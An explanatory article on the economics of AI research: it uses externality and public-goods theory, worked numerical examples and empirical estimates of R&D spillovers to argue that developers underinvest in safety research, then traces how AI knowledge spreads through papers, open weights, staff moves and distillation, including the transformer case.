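# Positive externalities in AI research: why developers earn less from safety work than society gains

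## Externalities, public goods and the two returns to research

An externality is a benefit or cost to somewho did not choose it and neither pays nor is paid for it. It is called positive if it is a benefit and negative if it is a cost. Research produces unusually many positive externalities because it yields knowledge, which is easy to copy and hard to keep to oneself. Whoever pays for a discovery therefore tends to receive only part of its value.

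Developers, the companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, pay for much of the research in the field. They do both capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which aims to reduce the harm those systems cause. Safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its designers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation, and protection against misuse.

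Suppose a developer finds and publishes a way to train a model to refuse to help make a nerve agent, however cleverly a user phrases the request. Rival developers copy the method for free, and people who have never used a chatbot face a slightly lower risk of being poisoned. Both benefits are positive externalities. If the same developer releases a voice model that makes telephone fraud cheap, the victims' lost savings are a negative externality.

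The private return to research is what its funder gains. The social return is the total gain to everyone, including the funder, minus any harm the research causes. For the nerve-agent method, the private return might consist of a few corporate customers who prefer a safer product and some avoided lawsuits. The social return also includes what the rivals and strangers gained. A developer that considers only its own finances has no reason to count what others gain.

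Economists have worked with this distinction for about a century. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou described cases in which a person A serves a paying customer B and also helps or hurts other people. A cannot collect payment from the people helped, and the people hurt cannot make A compensate them. Pigou's examples of unpaid help include lighthouses, whose light reaches ships that pay no toll, and lamps at the doors of private houses, which also light the street. He called scientific research and the improvement of industrial processes "most important of all". Inventors often can neither patent an improvement nor keep it secret, so their extra reward soon passes to the public in lower prices. His examples of harm include a factory that spoils a residential street and the drink trade, which does not pay for the extra policemen and prisons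 it makes necessary.

Pigou's list of unpaid services also includes the money factories spend on preventing smoke, which is a closer match for AI safety than the lighthouse. This spending is an unpaid benefit to the neighbours only because the factory doesn't pay for the blackened walls and extra laundry its smoke causes. If it were charged for that damage, preventing smoke would save it money. Much of the positive externality from safety research arises in the same way. A developer bears only some of the harm its systems do, so it gains only some of the benefit of reducing that harm. The rest of the externality comes from spillovers, meaning knowledge that one party produces and another uses without payment, as when rivals copy a published method. Spillovers would exist even if every developer paid in full for the damage it caused.

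### Rivalry, exclusion and appropriability

How much a researcher can earn from a result depends partly on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for others. The weights of a trained model (the numbers that store what it has learned) are non-rival because copying them takes nothing away from the original, whereas an hour on an AI chip is rival. A good is excludable if its holder can withhold it from those who do not pay. Weights are excludable while they stay on a developer's own servers, but in practice they stop being excludable once they are posted on the internet. Excludability therefore depends a good deal on law, secrecy and the holder's choices, while non-rivalry is more or less a fact about the good itself.

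| | Its holder can withhold it | Nobody can withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rival** | An hour on an AI chip | A published test set, which loses its value as developers train on it |
| **Non-rival** | An unpublished training method | A lower chance of an AI-assisted pandemic |

The bottom right cell holds public goods, which are non-rival and not excludable. A club good is non-rival within a group that can exclude outsiders. For example, several developers might privately share details of attacks on their models.

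Both properties were recognized before they were paired. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits the pairing to the economist Richard Musgrave, who first used both criteria together in 1969 and published the four-cell table with Peggy Musgrave in 1973. Richard Musgrave had explained in a 1939 footnote why failure to exclude matters. If many people share the cost of a service, any one of them can pay less without noticeably shrinking it, and keep the saving. If they all reason this way, the service dwindles. Economists now call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others.

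Appropriability is the share of a research result's total value that its producer can turn into its own gain. It is easy to confuse with excludability, and the difference matters for safety research. If a developer discovers how to make its models refuse bioweapons requests and keeps the method secret, the knowledge is fully excludable. Appropriability may still be very low, because most of the value lies in lower risk to strangers, who benefit even if they have never heard of the technique. Secrecy doesn't make them pay, and it reduces the technique's total value by stopping other developers from using it. By contrast, a developer that finds a way to halve the cost of running a model can keep much of the saving by keeping the method secret.

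### How much of a public good is enough

The standard answer comes from "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", a 1954 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson considered goods for which one person's use "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good" (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay). He asked what condition the quantity of such a good must meet so that nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

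The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive his result for two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat of some size and spend the rest of their money on private things. The method is to make Cecil as well off as possible while holding Dorothy's well-being fixed and staying within their joint budget. At the best size, the amount of private consumption that Cecil would give up for a slightly larger flat, plus the amount Dorothy would give up, equals what the extra space costs. Their two valuations add together because both of them live in the same extra square metre. With *n* people and everything in money, the condition reads:

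MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is a person's marginal benefit, the gain from one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of that unit. A developer deciding for itself applies a shorter condition:

MB of the developer = MC

The private and social returns to an ordinary private good, such as an hour on a chip, are the same because only the buyer benefits. For a public good, they can differ greatly. Suppose another month of safety testing costs $1 million and is worth $100,000 to the developer and $2 each to a million other people. The total benefit is $2.1 million, so the month is well worth paying for, but the developer will not pay for it because its own benefit is less than the cost.

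If the developer charges enough to be repaid for the research, the price turns away some people who could have used the result at no extra cost. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out that excluding anyone is inefficient once such a good exists, because extra users add nothing to its cost. Billing beneficiaries for what the research is worth to them doesn't work either, because they can hide their true valuations in the hope that others will pay. Nobody can therefore observe the sum on the left of the condition. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* attributes this argument to Samuelson and explains that the problem undermines voluntary public funding as thoroughly as it undermines the market. Samuelson's 1955 follow-up, *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, describes the "fatal inability" of any decentralized market or voting mechanism to reach the optimum.

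*Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009) recalls that the 1954 paper attracted strong criticism as well as a large following. The economist Stephen Enke objected that most things governments provide are not pure public goods, because a highway or a hospital serves each user better when fewer others use it. Samuelson agreed, and replied that his model was a polar case. Hammond quotes his remark that a thing's absence from the South Pole "does not logically place it at the North Pole". AI safety research also falls between the poles. A developer sells some of it to customers as reliability and could keep some of it secret, while some of it reaches everyone. The condition still applies to such mixtures, provided the sum includes each person's gain from the next unit, whether or not they pay for it.

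### What makes up the social return

For research by a firm with competitors, the social return has six parts:

social return = private return + customers' unpaid gain + gain to others who use the knowledge + risk removed from third parties − rivals' lost profit − added harm

Customers' unpaid gain is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. The others who use the knowledge may be university researchers, start-ups or rival developers. Third parties are people affected by the developer's systems who are not the developer, its customers or its rivals. Added harm includes only harm to people other than the developer, because any damages the developer pays in court have already reduced its private return. Rivals can appear both as gainers, because they copy the method, and as losers, because they lose sales.

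The six-part sum subtracts rivals' losses so that it doesn't count a transfer between companies as new wealth. When customers switch to an innovator at much the same price, they gain little, and the profit that rivals lose becomes part of the innovator's private return. Economists call this business stealing, which is a private gain but not a social one. Pigou described something close to this subtraction as a "somewhat specious fallacy", but he had in mind people who wanted to hold back electric lighting because it would devalue the existing gasworks. When a better method forces prices down, he argued, buyers gain every pound that the old producers lose, so the loss is no net cost to society. He was right, and the six-part sum gives the same result as long as it includes both the rivals' loss and the buyers' gain, which cancel out.

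Two hypothetical projects show what the parts can add up to. The figures are in millions of dollars and exclude research costs. The developer pays those costs, so they lower both returns by the same amount.

| | A published defence against misuse | A copycat feature that fraudsters also like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private return | 10 | 60 |
| + Customers' unpaid gain | 15 | 15 |
| + Gain to others who use the knowledge | 25 | 5 |
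| + Risk removed from third parties | 55 | 0 |
| − Rivals' lost profit | 5 | 50 |
| − Added harm | 0 | 20 |
| **= Social return** | **100** | **10** |
| Social return minus private return | +90 | −50 |

The gap between social and private returns can be positive or negative. If each project costs $30 million, the developer drops the first, which would have left society $70 million better off, and goes ahead with the second, which leaves society $20 million worse off. The gap is not by definition positive for safety research or negative for capability research. A capability result that thousands of other firms use may have a very large positive gap, while a safety feature that mainly wins a contract from a rival with an equally safe product may have a negative one.

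### A worked example

Another invented example shows how low appropriability leads to too little spending. A single developer spends *x* million dollars on safety research, and the total benefit to society is 100·ln(1+*x*) million dollars. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so the first million dollars of spending adds about $69 million to the total, the tenth about $9.5 million, and the hundredth about $1 million. The developer captures 10% of the benefit, or 10·ln(1+*x*) million dollars.

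The next dollar spent on safety research is worth 100/(1+*x*) dollars to society and 10/(1+*x*) dollars to the developer. Under Samuelson's condition, spending should rise until the next dollar is worth one dollar to society, which happens at *x* = 99. The value of the next dollar to the developer falls to one dollar at *x* = 9.

| $ million | Developer's choice | Social optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
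| Spending | 9 | 99 |
| Total benefit | 230.3 | 460.5 |
| Total benefit minus spending | 221.3 | 361.5 |
| Developer's own gain minus spending | 14.0 | −52.9 |

Society loses about $140 million by leaving the choice to the developer. That is a little under 40% of the net benefit on offer, although the developer spends less than a tenth of the right amount. The loss is smaller than the shortfall in spending might suggest because the most valuable research comes first, and the developer does do that part. The bottom row is the reason why exhortation will not get far. Spending the socially best amount would turn the developer's profit of $14 million on the research into a loss of nearly $53 million. (A subsidy of 90 cents on each dollar would move its choice to exactly 99; a second developer able to use the results for free would change the sums again.)

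### Why the next dollar matters

In the example, the 90% of the benefit that goes to other people correctly measures the underinvestment, because the developer captures the same tenth of the benefit from every dollar. In other cases, the share that goes to other people can overstate or understate the underinvestment.

In a variant of the example, the developer's own gain is 40·ln(1+*x*), while everyone else gets a flat $60 million once spending passes $10 million. This could happen if the first $10 million pays for a basic set of tests that the whole industry copies, and later work is useful only for the developer's own product. The developer now spends $39 million, which is also the socially best amount because spending beyond the first $10 million doesn't benefit anyone else. The research has a positive externality of $60 million, but the developer does not underinvest. A subsidy would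 only buy extra research worth less than it costs.

Suppose the total benefit is the original 100·ln(1+*x*), but the developer captures all of the benefit from its first $9 million of research, because customers insist on basic reliability and pay fully for it, and none of the benefit from any further spending. The developer therefore stops at $9 million. An auditor would find no unpaid benefits from the research done so far, yet the next dollar would bring society about $10, and the loss from stopping is the same $140 million as before.

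Whether a developer should spend more on research depends on how much the next dollar would benefit others without the developer being paid for it, and on whether that dollar would do more good elsewhere. Pigou framed the problem this way from the start, comparing what a "given (*r*th) increment of investment" yields to the investor with what it yields to everybody. *The Economics of Welfare* argues that money is best placed when the last unit yields the same to society in every use, so the one dollar of cost in these calculations stands for whatever else that dollar could have done. Even a reliable measure of the average benefit of past research to outsiders would therefore not show by itself that a developer should spend more now.

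Pigou's example of tenant farmers shows how the gap between private and social returns can change as investment increases. A tenant who won't be compensated for improvements when his lease ends still has reason to look after the land in the early years of a long lease, because he will receive most of the benefit. Towards the end he will not, and he may deplete the soil so much that yields stay low for years. Safety spending could plausibly follow a similar pattern, with developers first addressing failures that their own customers would notice and then dangers that fall mostly on strangers. If so, private and social returns would be close together at first and diverge around the point where the developer stops spending.

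## Measured gaps between private and social returns to research and development

Economists have argued since the late 1950s that companies underfund research, and that the shortfall is worst for basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product. Richard Nelson made the case in a 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", and Kenneth Arrow extended it to invention in general in 1962. Both reasoned from the unusual properties of knowledge as a product and did not measure the gap between private and social returns. Most measurements came later.

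### Why basic research pays its funder least

Nelson based his argument on how hard it is to predict where a basic finding will be useful. One of his examples is Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain, and they fell ill but recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he turned his research to finding out why. A company that had paid for the original experiment would have profited from the answer only if it happened to be in the right line of business. Nelson therefore expected basic research to come mainly from companies with many different products, since they have more chances to use whatever they find. He thought this variety mattered more than a company's size or monopoly power.

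Even a company with a broad range of products has trouble capturing the returns from its basic research. Nelson assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature, so the company must either keep its finding secret or let competitors use it. The payoff may also come too late for a firm worried about surviving the next few years. Nelson inferred that if private laboratories do any basic research, they presumably stop at the point where the next dollar only just pays for itself. If that dollar also benefits outsiders, society should want more of the research than it is getting. He admitted that the argument isn't conclusive, because public and private research may not be interchangeable.

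*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) traced the shortfall to uncertainty, indivisibility and the difficulty of owning information. Nobody can predict the results of research from the money that goes in, so firms that dislike risk will avoid it. Insurance doesn't solve this because insurers can't tell bad luck from lack of effort, and a policy that paid out whenever a new product failed would weaken the incentive to make it succeed. A large company that runs many small projects can act as its own insurer, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

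Discovering a production method costs the same whether one factory uses it or a thousand do. Information is indivisible in this sense, so it has the same pricing problem as any public good. Charging for it discourages people from using it, but the inventor isn't paid if it is free.

Information is also hard to sell because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox". The first buyer can also pass the information on at almost no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Patents only partly help. Arrow imagined tests showing that some metal resists high heat. Under a complete patent system, everyone who used the metal for that reason would have to pay, as would any chemist whom the result prompted to test related metals and anyone who benefited from the chemist's discoveries. No court could administer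 such a system. Basic research is affected most because its results serve only as inputs to other research, where their value is hardest to trace and most likely to be underestimated.

Arrow also showed that a perfect patent would not close the gap. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units of a product when its price is *p* dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. In a competitive industry the price is $60 and customers buy 40 units. An outside inventor then patents a way to make each unit for $50. Producers will pay a royalty of up to the $10 they save on each unit, so the inventor earns $400. A monopolist has less incentive to invent because it already earns $400 with the old method. The same invention would raise its profit to $625, a gain of only $225. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for an invention that cuts the cost to $10. All figures exclude the cost of the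 research.

| Annual gain in dollars | Cost falls from $60 to $50 | Cost falls from $60 to $10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monopolist that invents the method itself | 225 | 1,625 |
| Outside inventor licensing a competitive industry | 400 | 2,025 |
| Society, with the inventor charging royalties | 400 | 2,237.50 |
| Society, if producers could use the method free | 450 | 3,250 |

The outside inventor captures 89% of what the small invention could be worth to society and 62% of what the large one could be worth. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions. (Nelson had thought monopolists better placed to fund research because they can hold on to a finding until it becomes useful. Arrow granted that a monopolist might appropriate more, but this advantage has to outweigh the weaker motive.)

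In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his early work almost half a century later, but he had been wrong about patents. American courts had allowed patents on purified natural substances and isolated genes. He thought this was harmful because the owner of a patent on a scientific finding can shut out other researchers who would have built on it. Stronger ownership may therefore raise the private return to a piece of science and slow the technology that depends on it.

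Nelson also withdrew his view that basic researchers take little interest in applications. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley developed new theory to explain it. Nelson counted computer science among the fields where researchers seek deep understanding with practical problems in mind. In such fields, a company may see more profit in basic research than the 1959 argument implies.

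### Separating spillovers from business stealing

Arrow doubted that governments could calculate the right amount of research in advance. He thought they could at most estimate the returns on past research and adjust their spending accordingly. These returns are hard to estimate because another company's research and development (R&D) can help a firm by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. A simple test of whether companies do better when others do more R&D combines the two effects, so large spillovers and heavy business stealing could cancel out and show no effect.

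Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the effects of spillovers and rivalry by measuring how close American firms were in technology and in product markets. Two companies that patent similar signal-processing circuits, one for hearing aids and the other for car radar, might learn from each other but have no customers in common. A maker of petrol cars and a maker of electric cars may compete for the same buyers while using quite different engineering. Because firms that are close in one way aren't always close in the other, researchers can estimate each effect separately.

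For technology, the method starts by listing the share of each firm's patents in each of 426 patent classes. If *T*ᵢ is firm *i*'s list of shares, its closeness to firm *j* is:

closeness of *i* and *j* = (*T*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ) / (|*T*ᵢ| × |*T*ⱼ|)

The numerator multiplies the two firms' patent shares in each class and adds up the results. The denominator scales the sum to run from 0, for firms with no classes in common, to 1, for firms with identical shares. A firm with half its patents in chips and half in displays has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm that patents only in chips. The next step multiplies every other firm's R&D stock (built up from its past spending) by its closeness to the firm being studied and adds up the products. If the chip firm has a stock of $200 million, it contributes about $141 million to the pool of knowledge that the chip-and-display firm can draw on. A parallel calculation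 based on the industries in which firms make their sales gives the pool of R&D by product rivals.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the exercise with more firms and 15 more years of data. It compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected all firms in the same year. The table shows the estimated percentage change in a firm's results when the R&D in each pool rises by 1%.

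| | R&D by firms with similar technology | R&D by firms selling similar products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market value relative to fixed capital | +0.32 | −0.09 |
| Patents, weighted by later citations | +0.28 | −0.08 |
| Output from the same labour and capital | +0.24 | −0.01 (indistinguishable from zero) |

One would expect this pattern if the two pools capture different things. Research by technological neighbours makes a firm more productive and more valuable, while research by rivals makes it less valuable but no less productive, presumably because it loses customers or has to cut its prices.

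The last step turns these effects into rates of return. Lucking and colleagues multiplied them by the ratio of output to R&D stock, which was 2.345 for the median firm:

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6%

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The 0.015 is the percentage rise in a firm's output when its own R&D rises by 1%. The 0.086 is the effect of rivals' R&D on market value. The calculation halves this figure, assuming that half of a rival's loss is lost output and the rest is lower prices. The 0.231 is the effect of technological neighbours' R&D on output, estimated without rivals' R&D in the model.

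An extra dollar of R&D stock adds about 3.5 cents a year to the firm's own output through better production and about 10 cents through business taken from rivals. It also adds about 54 cents to the output of other firms that use similar technology. Roughly three quarters of the private return therefore comes from rivals' lost business, which the social return excludes. Even so, the spillover to other firms makes the social return much larger than the private return.

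| | Bloom and colleagues | Lucking and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 705 | 1,985 |
| Period | 1981–2001 | 1980–2015 |
| Social return | 55.0% | 57.7% |
| Private return | 20.7% | 13.6% |
| Social return divided by private return | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The ratio of social to private returns rose from about 3 to about 4 because the private return fell, while the social return hardly moved. The private return fell because the estimated effect of a firm's R&D on its own output dropped from 0.043 to 0.015, and the new sample also contains many more small and medium-sized firms. Lucking and colleagues concluded only that the gap may have widened somewhat, and found no evidence that it had narrowed. When they let the estimates vary over time, the social return was about 63% in 1985 and 60% in 2015. The main exception was the dot-com boom, when the effect of spillovers on market value was 48%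 larger than before and the effect of rivalry was 38% smaller, perhaps because investors were overexcited about anything involving research.

### How far to trust the rates of return

A breakthrough can raise research spending and company values across a field at once, even if no firm learns from another. This could look like a spillover in the data. To guard against this error, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives for R&D. If a tax credit leads some firms to do more research, and firms elsewhere that work on similar technology then do better, a breakthrough in the field is a less likely explanation.

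In the larger sample, this check cut the estimated effect of technological neighbours on market value from 0.32 to 0.10 and left it only weakly distinguishable from zero, which is a serious reason to doubt the market-value result. The social return is less in doubt because it relies on the productivity result, for which the tax-credit estimate was somewhat higher than the ordinary one (0.29 against 0.24). Using the tax-credit figures in the formula would give a social return of about 70%.

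The private return is less certain than the social return because it depends on the assumption that exactly half of a rival's loss is lost output. The private return would be 3.5% if none of the loss were lost output and 23.7% if all of it were. The social return would be 16 times the private return in the first case and a little under two and a half times in the second. A factor of four is a reasonable middle figure, but treating it as a precise measurement in other calculations would be a mistake. The formulas also treat all firms as alike in size and in their links to other firms, which they are not. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns for smaller firms, which tend to work in technological niches where few others can use their results.

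Both rates estimate the return on an additional dollar of research spending, so they are suited to deciding whether to spend more. But that dollar is spread across a typical firm's whole research programme, so a high return does not show which projects are underfunded. A government that paid for more research would have to pick particular projects.

Other economists have studied the whole economy instead of comparing firms. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of post-war technological progress was kept by the companies that produced it. He concluded that they kept only a tiny fraction, and that most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices. Comparisons between firms largely miss this benefit to consumers because they count what companies sell, not what the products are worth to buyers beyond the price. However,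 Nordhaus's estimate is an average over everything that innovators achieved, not an estimate for the next research project.

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers compared the value of economic growth with the total spent on producing it. Business stealing cancels out in these totals, and the spending already includes the waste when two laboratories discover the same thing. They found that the benefits were several times the cost, even under cautious assumptions. Their estimate is also an average, and it depends on how much of growth one credits to research.

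A related formula, which Lucking and colleagues used to check that their result was consistent with theories of growth, shows why that choice matters:

social return = σ × growth rate of knowledge / (R&D as a share of national income)

Here σ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of knowledge rises by 1%. If knowledge grows by 1% a year and a country spends 2.5% of its income on R&D, the social return is 40% when σ is 1 and 20% when σ is one half. The formula assumes that all new knowledge comes from measured research, that old knowledge hardly loses value, and that researchers do not duplicate one another's work. Relaxing any of these assumptions could change the answer a good deal.

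Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate the returns to publicly funded research in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). Federal research budgets respond to the state of the economy, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the research itself. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore examined major agencies' post-war research budgets and picked out changes made for other reasons. Increases in non-defence R&D raised business productivity after a long delay, and the implied returns were high enough to suggest substantial underfunding. This is probably the best evidence here that a deliberate increase in spending produces economic returns. But it concerns research that government agencies chose to fund, so it offers little guidance on what research a private company would do with a subsidy.

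### When rivals use the research

A firm can lose existing business from a spillover, in addition to failing to collect on the benefits to others. A hearing-aid company loses nothing it had before if its discovery helps a radar company, but it loses sales if the discovery helps a competing hearing-aid company.

Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer tested whether firms respond to this difference in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021). They linked American companies' scientific publications to the patents that cite them, and so could see whether a company's science fed into its own inventions or into a competitor's. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. This is closer to the incentive problem than an overall rate of return, because it concerns what companies do about spillovers.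 Citations are an incomplete record of who used what, though, and a company that stops publishing may still be doing the research in secret. (AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to publish a method or release a model.)

Rivalry can also produce too much research. Suppose ten companies compete for a patent that will be worth $100 million to the winner. If their chances are equal, each can justify spending nearly $10 million, and together they may spend nearly $100 million. If one company working alone would have made the same discovery three months later for $10 million, society has spent about $90 million more to get the discovery three months earlier.

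The larger sample contains hints of such behaviour. When rivals' R&D rose by 10%, a firm's own R&D rose by about 5.4% relative to its sales, yet its patents fell slightly. Firms that were racing and losing would show this pattern. Lucking and colleagues instead explained the fall in patents by saying that rivals' research makes a firm's own research less valuable, so the firm has less reason to patent. Their reported data do not show which explanation is right.

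Business stealing would eliminate the gap in their formula only if the effect of rivals' R&D on market value were more than five times as large as estimated. General overinvestment is therefore unlikely among the firms they studied, though a few industries could still be overinvesting. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, the National Academies acknowledged serious theoretical objections to subsidizing R&D but also judged that the evidence favoured the presumption that markets spend too little on it.

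### Applying the estimates to AI developers

The larger sample includes only publicly listed firms that applied for an American patent between 1970 and 2006. This excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were founded well after that period. The sample could include some older technology companies that now build AI models, but the estimates would reflect everything those companies did rather than their AI research in particular.

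The gap between private and social returns could be larger or smaller for AI developers than average. They work on similar methods, which favours large spillovers, but they also sell similar products to the same customers, so more of their private return may come at one another's expense. Economists can study these effects in ordinary firms because many use similar methods but sell in different markets, or the reverse. They would have little to compare among a handful of AI developers with similar methods and markets.

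A larger problem for safety research is that the comparisons between firms define the social return as a change in companies' output, which leaves out most of the harm and protection that fall on third parties. A method that stopped someone from using an AI model to build a biological weapon would count only if it raised companies' sales, and only by that amount. A model that made fraud cheaper would count as a benefit if it sold well, and the victims' losses would count only if they reduced some company's output. The 57.7% figure could therefore be far too low for the safety method and far too high for the model that aids fraud.

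## Who pays for basic AI research and who benefits

Estimates for ordinary companies are of little use for understanding AI developers, so it helps to look at how AI research results spread. A result can reach others beyond the developer that paid for it through published papers, open-source software (code that anyone may read, run and change), model weights posted online, or employees who take jobs elsewhere. It can also leak through distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs.

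| Route | What passes | How quickly | How the producer can limit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | An idea, often with enough detail to rebuild it | On publication | Delay or withhold the paper, or patent the idea |
| Open-source software | A working version of the idea | On release | Keep the code private |
| Open weights | A finished model | On release | Keep the weights private |
| Staff | Judgement, unpublished methods, knowledge of what failed | On starting the new job | Pay more, or write contracts that delay the move |
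| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities, without its weights | Days to months after the model goes on sale | Restrict access, hide the model's reasoning, block bulk users |

People who download a model's weights get the result of a training run without paying for one, which they would still have to do if they had only read a paper. They may not learn how to make the next model, because developers often post weights without the training data or code. As Jamison and Yu (2026) point out in *Competing for the Future of AI*, other people can immediately copy posted weights and pass them on, so the developer can't take them back.

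The knowledge that departing staff take with them is harder to define. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) mentions judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, which go beyond anything in papers or code. Employers can slow the loss by contract. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was making some departing staff stay out of the industry for up to a year. Jamison and Yu put the time between major model generations at roughly six to nine months, so a good deal of what someone knows will be out of date after a year away.

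A company can distil a rival's model by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This skips much of the expensive work of finding out what a good answer looks like. In 2023 a group at Stanford University spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and less than $100 on training a small Meta model to imitate them. The resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like the original in a brief comparison. Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) reported that such copies picked up ChatGPT's style far better than its accuracy. Reasoning seems to transfer better. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released small models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model, and they were very good at mathematics for their size. A developer can forbid distillation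 in its terms of use and look out for suspicious accounts, but it can't prevent distillation completely while it sells the answers that copiers train on.

### What became of the transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Eight researchers did the work at Google. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, with each step depending on the one before. A transformer uses a technique called attention to relate every word in a passage directly to every other word, so chips can process the whole passage at once during training.

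The transformer scored 41.8 on a standard English-to-French test. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 41.3, and it combined several models and used about fifty times as much computation. The transformer's final training run took three and a half days on eight chips, or 672 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,300 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Most of the project's cost must have been salaries and failed designs. "Attention Is All You Need" mentions "countless model variants" in its note on who did what, and anyone who read the paper could use the final design without testing those variants.

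Google also published code, and Uszkoreit (2017) explained the design in *Transformer*, a post on the company's research blog that August. By 2018, Google had used the design to build the language model BERT, and OpenAI had used it to build GPT. Google was using BERT in its search engine by the end of 2019. The design, developed for translation, also helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. Google saw ChatGPT as a possible threat to its dominance in search, its main business, according to Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race*.

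All eight authors left too. Axios' *Investing in the "AI mafias"* (2023) listed Cohere, Adept, Character AI, NEAR Protocol and Inceptive among the companies they had started, and reported that the companies had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of his Character AI team. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI.

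Google holds an American patent on the transformer, Gomez, Jones and colleagues' *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2020), which credits all eight authors. A commenter in the forum thread *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* argues that it covers only designs with both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. OpenAI's GPT-2 has only a decoder. This is one person's reading, not a legal ruling, but the patent did not stop OpenAI from building on the design, whatever it covers.

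Nobody can say what percentage of the transformer's value Google kept, because neither the total nor Google's part of it is known. Researchers in Montreal and Bremen had published the attention mechanism in 2014, and by 2016 others had used a form of it without the old word-by-word design on a narrower task. If someone else would have published the transformer eighteen months later, Google's paper contributed eighteen months of earlier use, not the full value of every product that contains a transformer.

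Google's share of the benefit is just as hard to isolate. It includes better search and translation, cheaper computing, and whatever Google's own models gained from outsiders' improvements to the design. An estimate would also have to subtract any business Google lost to companies that used its idea. The $2 billion doesn't measure this benefit, since it paid for people's future work and not the paper.

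Google did not keep the idea to itself, and much of the benefit went to competitors. Google would not necessarily have done better by keeping quiet, since the researchers could still have left and taken the idea with them. The case is also very unusual, as other researchers have cited the paper more than 150,000 times. The average AI paper creates far less value, so far less of it reaches others.

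### Why developers publish at all

Companies publish research partly to recruit, since many researchers want credit for their work outside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. DeepMind's share of the hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from almost half in 2022–23 to less than a fifth by 2025–26, which Zeki's researchers suspect was partly because of stricter publishing rules.

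This is weak evidence on its own, because DeepMind was also moving towards commercial products at the time, and rivals were offering enormous sums.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how they train their best models either, yet in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22.

Companies also gain citations and standing from publishing their research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) concludes that large technology companies now depend less on top AI conferences to get their work noticed and cited.

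A company may also need to do research to understand other people's. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called the ability to understand and use outside research absorptive capacity. Someone who has trained transformers is more able to judge which new transformer papers are worth trying. This is a better explanation of why companies do basic research than of why they publish it, though publishing does bring their staff into contact with outsiders, who find mistakes and suggest improvements.

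Finally, a developer may give a model away because it sells something that goes with it, such as cloud computing or technical support. Jamison and Yu tried to measure what developers gain from openness, using 28 months of data from Hugging Face, a website where developers post models. They scored each model's openness and quality from 0 to 1 and estimated how openness affects the number of application makers who adopt it:

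effect of openness on adoption = 6.453 − 14.923 × quality

Adoption here is measured on a logarithmic scale, relative to using no model. For a model of median quality (0.169), raising the openness score by 0.1 goes with about 48% more adoption. For the best model in the data (0.575), the same increase goes with about 19% less. The relationship turns negative at a quality of about 0.43, which fits the finding that developers open their models less as they approach the frontier. One possible reason is that few users can afford to run a very large model themselves, so free weights are less useful to them.

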